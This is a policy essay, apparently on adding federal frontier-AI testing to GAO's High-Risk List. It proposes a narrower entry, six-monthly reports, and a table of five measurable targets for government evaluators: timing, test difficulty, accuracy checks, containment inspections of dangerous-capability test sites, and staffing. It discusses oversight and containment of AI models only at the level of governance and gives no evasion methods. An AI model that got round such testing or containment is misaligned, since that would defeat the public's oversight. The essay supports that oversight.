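The best argument against adding AI oversight to GAO's High-Risk List is that GAO rates agencies on their duties, and no US agency yet has a legal duty to oversee frontier developers. GAO also discusses AI under cybersecurity. A broad entry called "AI oversight" could therefore stay on the list for decades without anyone knowing what would get it removed. Judging by the areas GAO added between 2003 and 2019, an entry added in 2027 would have about a one in seven chance of being removed by 2033.

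GAO could improve those odds by listing something narrower, such as the federal government's ability to test frontier models. CAISI already does this testing, so GAO would have something to rate even if the FRONTIER Act never passed. A narrow entry would be worth adding in 2027 because it could help long before it came off the list. GAO would record staff, tests and results from the start, and Congress could see whether they were improving.

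Ratings every two years would be too slow for AI. Congress could require a report on AI testing every six months, like the one the Department of Homeland Security sends GAO on the department's management. GAO would need its own AI specialists to judge the reports, and it is still trying to hire them.

### A checkable end state

As with flood insurance, an end state for AI oversight could describe what the overseers can do, since no government will be able to declare AI permanently safe. The table lists five possible targets, with example numbers that GAO could adjust after a year of data.

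| What to measure | Possible target | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Government evaluators finish testing every frontier model before its developer releases it or uses it widely in-house | GAO, from the dates |
| Difficulty | For each major risk, the strongest model still fails some of the tests | The British institute |
| Accuracy | A second team repeats two assessments a year and reaches the same conclusions | A team from outside the testing centre |
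| Containment | Specialists inspect every site that tests dangerous abilities once a year and fix any way out | Government cybersecurity experts |
| Staff | The testing centre keeps 90 percent of its technical posts filled for two years | GAO, from payroll records |

The difficulty target would rise automatically as models improved. Evaluators would have to keep building harder tests to meet it, since GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time on Zero Energy. If a model failed some of the tests, evaluators would know roughly how capable it was, though it would not necessarily be safe.

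The accuracy target guards against what happened with security clearances, where officials met their time targets without knowing how good the investigations were. If a centre rushed its tests to meet the timing target, a second team would probably find its mistakes.

GAO could take the area off the list once the centre had met all five targets for two years in a row, including at least one year when a developer released a much stronger model. It would then keep checking the numbers every six months. Two missed targets in a row would trigger a review, so GAO could act without waiting for a backlog or an accident.
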